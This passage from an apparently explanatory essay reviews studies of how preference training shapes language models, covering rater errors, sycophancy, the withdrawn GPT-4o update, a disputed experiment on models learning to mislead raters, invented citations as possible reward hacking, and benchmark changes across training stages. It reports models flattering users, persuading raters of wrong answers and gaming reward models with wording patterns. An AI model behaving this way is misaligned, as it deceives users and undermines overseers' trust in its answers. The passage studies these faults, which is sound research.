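In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating the most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

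Crowdworkers also struggled to judge a text's facts separately from its other qualities. To check their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. They probably formed a poor impression of the whole text and assumed its facts were wrong too.

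A confident tone can also hide errors. In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the unsure answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality.

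That correlation doesn't prove that a confident tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound surer. Some superficial features are also useful signs of accuracy. Crowdworkers tended to rate answers in complex language higher, and those answers contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count.

A simple calculation shows how raters who miss errors can reward guessing. Suppose an answer scores 1 if the rater accepts it and −1 if the rater spots an error, while admitting ignorance scores 0. If a model's guess is right with probability p, and the rater spots a fraction d of wrong answers, the average score for a confident guess is

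1 − 2d(1 − p)

When an expert spots every error, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. When a rater spots 40% of errors, guessing always raises it, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores 0.2 on average. A harsher penalty for errors would help, but it would apply only to the errors that raters notice.

It is less clear whether preference training has made real models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the two models also differ in other ways.

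### Raters and agreeable answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether people favoured answers that agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, the company's public set of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

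Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions to test what happens when truth and agreement conflict. For each one, crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, scoring the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

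The same reward model preferred an agreeing answer to an unexplained correction 95% of the time. That figure probably reflects a preference for full answers as much as sycophancy. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. Raters rarely see errors this persuasive in ordinary preference training.

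*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Meta, treats agreeing with a user as a fault only if the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. The earlier analysis of HH-RLHF did not make this distinction. The Meta researchers used an AI judge to measure how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers applied it to three sets of human preferences, including Arena votes and Community Alignment, which records choices by people in five countries.

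| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between "more" and "less", all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| The same difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
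| The same difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this is good judgement, since people liked agreement with valid factual claims more than agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets.

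The exception is Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, while the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only imagined having written the request. This fits the earlier suspicion that people favour agreement most when the mistake is their own. But the datasets also differ in the answers shown, the instructions and the people choosing, so the comparison can't establish that as the cause.

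Training can amplify even a weak preference, as the covariance result showed, but in practice the effects are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give biased feedback on work the user claimed to like or dislike. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

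Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Inserting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

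### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI reports that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

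Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to support this because OpenAI did not yet have a test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions and later called this decision "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

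In this episode, OpenAI optimised partly for what users liked, and experts noticed a fault that users' ratings had not revealed. But the episode is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, whereas preference training compares two. And if the main reward had previously restrained sycophancy, then a reward doesn't necessarily encourage it.

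The fault also appeared in tone and personality. Ordinary users could tell whether an answer pleased them, but not whether weeks of such answers would be good for them. As with repetitive fiction, the problem builds up over many answers, so judging them one at a time missed it.

### An experiment on misleading raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at being right. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters and compared their work before and after.

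For the passage task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on such arguments and another on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of its tests, which is a weak automatic check rather than preference training. They chose this check because people in a pilot study had judged programs similarly, by trying two or three simple tests of their own.

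Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the passage answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, but they had only three minutes for each passage answer and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

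| | Passages, Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the answer | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| People's verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three runs. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

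With the task-specific reward, people's accuracy fell from 57% to about 42%, worse than tossing a coin. Taken at face value, this means that rater accuracy on the same task can change as the model is trained. Raters might judge a model's early answers fairly well, then become unreliable as training removes the obvious signs of error and leaves the subtle ones. In examples from Wen and colleagues, a model defending a wrong answer before training might start by arguing for A and end by arguing for B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing.

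### The missing passages

But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a basic problem with the passage experiments. During training, the reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

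The model being trained saw only a short piece of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that had to guess on 87% of the questions and answered the rest perfectly would reach only 57% accuracy. The original model was already at about 52%, so it had little room to improve. In the reruns, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

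Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with the Arena reward. They gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The missing text explains only part of the difference. When they kept the newer model and the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done when they reran the original experiment. The decline therefore depended partly on the older model or the way it had to answer, while the large improvement depended on having the full passages.

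They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining wrong answers. They also did not rerun the passage experiment with the task-specific reward, although the reward model in that experiment had the same problem.

They did not retrain the programming model either, but they found milder faults in its setup. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Wen and colleagues had found that programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on their own simple tests. Training on simple tests might have made the programs harder to read, but so might the token limit.

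Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They also argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it. They stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead without anyone intending it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned either restriction, and that a developer who noticed them would treat them as bugs. They accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading answers, but think the experiment shows little about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

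The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about typical training, but its reward model was in much the same position as a lay rater judging a company valuation. However, a model asked for a valuation may have the company's accounts, whereas the model trained in this experiment usually lacked the facts as well. A fairer test would give the full passage to the model being trained and vary only whether the reward model sees it. If accuracy rose only when the reward model could read the passage, that would strongly support the prediction. Neither team ran this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 49% to 72% came from better rewards and how much from the trained model being able to read the passage.

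### Agreement learned from neutral examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also become more sycophantic without raters who prefer agreement. The researchers studied OLMo 3, whose developers have published its training data and the versions of the model after each training stage. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer. The 11 challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook proved the model wrong.

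After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter version abandoned a correct answer 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after DPO and stayed near that level after RLVR. The DPO data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation, and in only 11 of them did a user correct a fact. None of those 11 showed a model abandoning a correct answer to please the user.

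A more general preference for agreement doesn't explain the result either. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone inspecting these pairs would reasonably have expected training on them to make the model less sycophantic.

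The explanation seems to lie in how the developers made the pairs. For about half of them, nobody compared the two answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's would usually be better. In that case, the DPO reward that best explains the choices is

r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write answer y. Training on this reward moves the new model towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one. The large model writes better answers, but it also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. The new model apparently learned both.

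Blank and colleagues tested this by training on those pairs alone, which raised the rate at which the model gave in from 12% to 35%. Training with the labels reversed, so that DPO favoured the small model's answers, lowered the rate from 12% to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on pairs written by different combinations of large and small models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

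The faint signal is hard to remove. Filtering out the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, and training on a random 75,000 of the pairs produced the full effect. Training the model to imitate only the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the other open model Blank and colleagues examined, sycophancy fell slightly from SFT to DPO. Its developers had used GPT-based judges to compare answers from a varied pool of models, so the chosen answers did not all come from one sycophantic source. When Blank and colleagues used the large and small Qwen models to rewrite the answers to the same requests, sycophancy more than doubled.

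So lay raters are not the only source of sycophancy, and replacing them with experts might not cure it. But the researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured only one kind of sycophancy. They also tested only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so the test can't distinguish a model that keeps an answer because it is correct from one that never changes its answers. The model trained on reversed labels might have been just as likely to keep a wrong answer.

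### References that don't exist

References make an answer look well supported, and a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell real ones from invented ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether post-training (SFT and all later stages) teaches models to exploit this. Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods, then asked models 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine.

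Some questions called for well-known works, some for real but obscure ones, and some for works that did not exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent references because training rewards well-supported answers, invented references should increase most for the obscure works. A model probably can't recall those works, but an invented reference would look as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check.

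The main test used three families of open models, each with a base version and versions from three stages of post-training. Every model answered each question four times, with different instructions. For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones.

Most of this increase came before preference training. Across all the questions, the odds that an answer contained an invented reference were 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models, and 17 times as high after DPO and in the final models. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for about four fifths of the rise. Imitating example answers may teach a model to cite sources without teaching it which sources exist.

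The study did not find the predicted concentration on obscure works. With each stage, the odds rose about 9% more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones, but the uncertainty ranged from 2% less steeply to 21% more steeply. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised this to 83%, and the estimate became slightly negative. For works that did not exist, the odds rose less steeply than for well-known ones, possibly because models were already inventing many references there and had less room to get worse.

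Trained models are hard to compare with base models because base models rarely cite anything. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one reference, real or invented.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |

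Naboulsi counted an answer with no references as having no invented references. Suppose two models both invent a reference in 60% of the answers in which they cite anything. If the first cites in 10% of its answers and the second in 80%, their measured rates will be 6% and 48%, even though they are equally reliable when they cite. Some of the rise after training must therefore come from models citing more often. The base models' lower rate came more from failing to supply references than from honesty about gaps in their knowledge.

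A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, did cite, and it invented references in 48% of its answers to plain questions and in 72% when asked for sources, much like the trained models. Its training data may have included examples of chatbot answers, but Naboulsi could not explain the result.

The clearest finding, which doesn't depend on the comparison with base models, is that asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with invented references from 34% to 74% in the original set of trained models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it to only about 45%, so length alone isn't the main reason. The result was similar in law, science and medicine. Either reward hacking or ordinary instruction-following could explain it, since a model that follows a request for two references will invent them when it can't produce real ones.

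Naboulsi also built a simple judge that used only surface features, such as the number of references and whether the cited authors' names seemed plausible. It picked the trained OLMo 2 model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in 52% of pairs with equal numbers of references. This shows that a reward for citing more, with no check on whether the works exist, would favour the models that invented more of them. It doesn't show that raters count references, because Naboulsi trained the judge on answers from base and trained models rather than on people's choices.

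The exact rates are uncertain. An AI judge with web access classified most of the doubtful references as real or invented, and it became stricter partway through the study. In a check of 150 references, it identified 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the references it flagged were in fact invented. Naboulsi alone labelled that sample. The differences between training stages are more reliable than the rates. The study included no leading commercial models.

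Developers could have a program look up references during training and penalise the model for any that don't exist. This would not ensure that the legal or medical reasoning is sound, because a real case may not support the argument that cites it, and recognising that usually takes a lawyer.

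## What the preference stage changes, domain by domain

The study of invented references measured the same models at several stages of training. This is also the most direct way to test the prediction about letters and valuations, because measuring one model just before and just after preference training holds everything before that stage constant. Comparing successive products is less direct because they usually also differ in size and pretraining.

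Any change too large to be due to chance must then come from the preference stage. But that stage includes the requests, the answers being compared, the raters' choices and the training algorithm, so the raters' choices may not explain every change.

### One model and 14 sets of preferences

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues started from one SFT model, Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, and used DPO to train it separately on 14 public sets of preferences. They later repeated some of the runs with PPO. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks, which they grouped by ability:

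- Knowledge is the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and accounting.
- Reasoning combines school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with a collection of difficult puzzles.
- Coding covers short programs, which the researchers checked with tests.
- Truthfulness covers questions that invite a common misconception.
- Instruction following combines AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's, and IFEval, in which a program checks requirements such as a word limit.

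They also tested safety. The table shows the scores for the other five groups.

| Training after SFT | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| DPO, Arena votes from 2023 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| DPO, Arena votes from 2024 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
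| DPO, UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 54.4 |

In the last run, instruction following rose by about 10 points and truthfulness by about 15, while knowledge rose by only 0.6. Knowledge scores hardly changed with any of the 14 sets, staying between 54.7 and 55.7 after DPO.

This resembles the predicted pattern, but MMLU mainly tests what a model knows, and training on comparisons between answers teaches the model few new facts. The score might therefore have stayed the same even with perfect raters. The quality of a legal memo also depends on how the model uses its knowledge, for example whether it notices that an exception applies. Preference training could improve that without changing the MMLU score.

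The crowdworkers who made the comparisons in HH-RLHF weren't specialists, yet training on their choices raised truthfulness scores by nine points and instruction-following scores by only one. Some of those comparisons were about avoiding harm, which may have made the model more cautious about popular myths.

### Human votes and the fall in coding

Of these datasets, Arena's votes probably come closest to the judgements of lay raters using a chatbot. Training on the 2024 votes raised instruction-following scores by 6.5 points and lowered coding scores by 7.4. Lay voters may have rewarded pleasant answers and overlooked code that didn't work.

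However, other results make that explanation less likely. Training on Arena votes from 2023 raised the coding score slightly. Training on votes from Stack Exchange lowered it to 39.6, although many of those voters could presumably judge code, since the network's largest question-and-answer site is for programmers.

Coding scores also depended on the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained on a smaller sample of the Stack Exchange votes, the coding score was 42.4 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. With Nectar, a dataset with AI rankings, the scores were 39.0 and 45.6, respectively. They didn't try PPO with the 2024 Arena votes, so DPO may have caused much of the fall in that run.

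AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison of human and AI raters because it has one set of preferences from humans and another from GPT-4. Models trained on the two sets with DPO scored within two points of each other in every group. The model trained on GPT-4's preferences scored slightly higher on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, but its training set was also twice as large.

A better reward model, by contrast, helped some subjects more than others. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the GSM8K score after PPO from 53 to 58. The score on the newer version of AlpacaEval rose only from 26.1 to 26.7, and the average over all the benchmarks from 62.2 to 62.8. Perhaps the smaller reward model could already identify pleasant answers but often missed arithmetic mistakes. If so, this is evidence for the second premise, that the gain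 depends on how well the reward tracks real quality.

### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base version of a much larger model with the version after RLHF, so the comparison covers all the training between the two. The average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams rose from 73.7% to 74.0%.

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
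| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| GRE Verbal | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |

The changes don't follow how easily a lay rater could judge each subject. Scores rose on one mathematics exam and fell on the other, and they fell by almost seven percentage points on SAT Writing, which tests editing. Many of the changes amount to only a few questions. The GRE Quantitative change corresponds to a rise from 23 to 27 right answers out of 40, and the SAT Writing change to a fall from 40 to 37 out of 44.

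These exams are a weak test of the prediction. Choosing the best correction from a list is a different skill from writing a graceful letter, and the LSAT tests reading and reasoning rather than knowledge of the law. OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for written answers. It thought a fair comparison would be difficult because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

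### OLMo 3, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed results for OLMo 3, the open model in which DPO increased sycophancy. It gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which is mainly RLVR but uses an AI judge to score answers to general chat requests.

The table covers the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without reasoning at length first. Ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on another, so the last column shows the factor by which DPO multiplied the odds of success. An increase from 50% to 67%, for example, doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

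| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Change in odds from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, AI judge) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | × 2.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | × 2.1 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | × 4.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | × 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | × 0.9 |
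| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | × 1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 | × 1.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | × 1.1 |

DPO roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but it also greatly improved mathematics scores, and most lay raters can't judge mathematics. Measured by odds, AIME scores improved more than chat scores. MMLU scores again changed little.

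Most of these changes are too large to be measurement noise. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the same models repeatedly, scores typically varied by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2–0.3 on MATH, MMLU and LiveCodeBench. Training the model again from scratch could produce more variation.

The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model shows a similar pattern, except that coding also improved. DPO raised AlpacaEval from 42.2 to 69.7, MATH from 74.4 to 86.6 and LiveCodeBench from 35.4 to 49.6, but MMLU only from 79.0 to 81.9.

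### Preferences without lay raters

These results don't show that lay raters can teach mathematics, because OLMo 3's preferences didn't come from them. Some pairs set a large model's answer against a small model's. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 scored four answers to each request, and the developers paired the best with the worst.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained an earlier 7-billion-parameter version on each kind of pair separately.

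| Preferences used for DPO | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 65.5 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1's choices | 72.6 | 19.1 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model | 79.1 | 22.0 | 46.1 |
| Both | 80.0 | 21.1 | 49.8 |

Training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised AlpacaEval scores by about as much as training on unjudged pairs, but it raised MATH scores by only 7 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unjudged pairs. This could be a version of the predicted effect in an AI judge, if GPT-4.1 identifies good chat answers more reliably than correct calculations.

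The comparison has other possible explanations, though. GPT-4.1 also judged AlpacaEval, so training on its choices would help on that test. For the training data, GPT-4.1 compared answers from a varied pool of models, and these may have differed less in mathematical quality than the large and small models' answers did.

The difference between the chosen and rejected answers seems to matter more than the quality of the chosen ones. In an experiment with the Think model, which reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues trained the SFT model to imitate only the large model's answers. Its scores fell on all ten tests, from an average of 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired such answers with rejected ones from the small model, raised the average to 72.9.

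DPO should then help most on the tests where the large model beats the small one by the widest margin. Across the ten tests, that margin correlates with the gain from DPO at about 0.6. On AIME 2025, for instance, the large model scored 71.0 and the small one 15.2, and DPO raised the new model's score by 7.5 points. The evidence is thin, since leaving out IFEval alone lowers the correlation to about 0.4.

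DPO also raised the Think model's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model choose more reliably among answers it could already give. Pairs written by other models may therefore teach a model to do things it could rarely do before. A model gets no such outside help when a lay rater compares two of its own valuations.

### Preference training and automatic checks

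Ettinger and colleagues also compared preference training with automatic checks by giving the 7-billion-parameter Think model DPO alone, reinforcement learning alone, or both.

| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
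| All three | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 77.9 |

DPO helped competition mathematics as much as reinforcement learning did, and it helped programming more. Reinforcement learning was clearly better for following precise instructions, which a program can check. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that preference training can improve machine-checkable work when the preferred answers are better. If so, its weakness on expert-judged work would come from the preferences rather than the method.

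### When training continues

The two stages can also work against each other. Ettinger and colleagues first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training it to 2,300 steps.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
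| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

The longer training raised IFBench scores by another 20 points but removed the rest of DPO's AlpacaEval gain, even though about a fifth of the requests in this stage were general chat, with an AI judge providing the reward. In a smaller experiment, training only on precise instructions also lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on a mixture of subjects kept them high.

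A lower AlpacaEval score doesn't necessarily mean worse writing. Ettinger and colleagues say they don't love the style of the models that score highest on it, and that bold text and lists can easily become excessive. The longer training may have removed some of that style, but without human ratings of the writing, we can't tell whether it got worse.

Too much preference training can also affect domains differently. In OLMo 3, the chat benchmark AlpacaEval stopped improving after about 75,000–100,000 preference pairs, while the math benchmark AIME was still rising. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, AlpacaEval kept improving while GSM8K, another math benchmark, declined. So neither chat nor math always stops improving first, and the order may depend on whether the reward tracks correct reasoning or only an attractive style.

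*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) compares the effects of different rewards more directly. The researchers trained models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running the model's code, scores rose throughout training. On tasks where a reward model could compare the answer with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks such as creative writing, where the reward model had only a good answer from the SFT model for comparison, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell.

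The researchers also examined five million new training requests. On about 90% of them, the reward model preferred the new model's answer to the SFT model's best one. When they read the highest-scoring answers, they found that many were worse and that the model was using particular wording patterns to raise its score.

Shen and colleagues suggest one reason for the different limits. Automatic checks could distinguish answers that differed by only a few words, while the reward model that wasn't given a known solution mostly detected large differences. A changed sign in a valuation is a small difference, so such a reward model would probably miss it.

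This study supports the idea that accurate rewards allow heavier training, but the rewards applied to different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the difference. The study also describes mathematics scores in the same early run inconsistently, as rising and then falling in one passage and as improving steadily in another.

The results also count against a simple version of the prediction. Creative writing was among the tasks where training became harmful earliest, even though any reader can form an opinion of it. A reader may judge a story better than a reward model can, but training in this experiment relied on the reward model's judgement.

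### Whether gains stay in their subject

The prediction also assumes that training a model on comparisons between letters mostly improves the letters it writes. To find out which requests produced OLMo 3's gains, Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version on about 100,000 pairs from all subjects. They then removed one subject at a time, or filled half the mixture with additional requests from one subject.

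| Requests used for DPO | MATH | HumanEval+ (programming) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.2 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| All subjects | 67.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| No mathematics | 67.2 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 42.9 |
| Extra mathematics | 66.4 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 42.6 |
| No code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 40.6 |
| Extra code | 65.9 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 36.3 |

Scores on MATH rose by 11 points whether or not the training included the mathematics requests. Some requests in other categories may have contained mathematics, but the result is still a striking example of transfer between subjects.

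Adding code requests lowered the HumanEval+ score by almost 17 points but slightly raised the LiveCodeBench score, so the model probably didn't get worse at programming in general. Removing the instruction-following requests lowered the HumanEval+ score even further, to 48.3. HumanEval+ scores may depend heavily on something like answer format.

Transfer this wide could also improve valuations. But OLMo 3's chosen answers often came from a much stronger model, so even a chosen answer about travel plans might reflect more careful reasoning than the rejected one. A lay rater's choice between two well-written letters may contain much less information about careful reasoning.

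Ivison and colleagues found that their models were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step after PPO than after DPO, even without an example to follow. This habit could help in many subjects. A rater can reward clear steps without checking each one, and writing them out may help the model reach the right answer.

With PPO, a developer can add prompts without collecting new comparisons, but the reward model's judgments may not transfer to them. Using GSM8K's own training questions with a large reward model raised the score on that test from 46% to 62%. With a small reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts.

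In one run with Llama 3 and a large reward model, adding mathematics and code requests lowered the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6 and the coding score from 55.0 to 48.2. Such a large fall may mean the run went wrong. At the least, a developer can't rely on adding legal requests to improve legal answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another kind of transfer would help even if raters could never judge difficult work. People could train a model on questions they can answer and hope that it improves on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with the formula

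share of the gain recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

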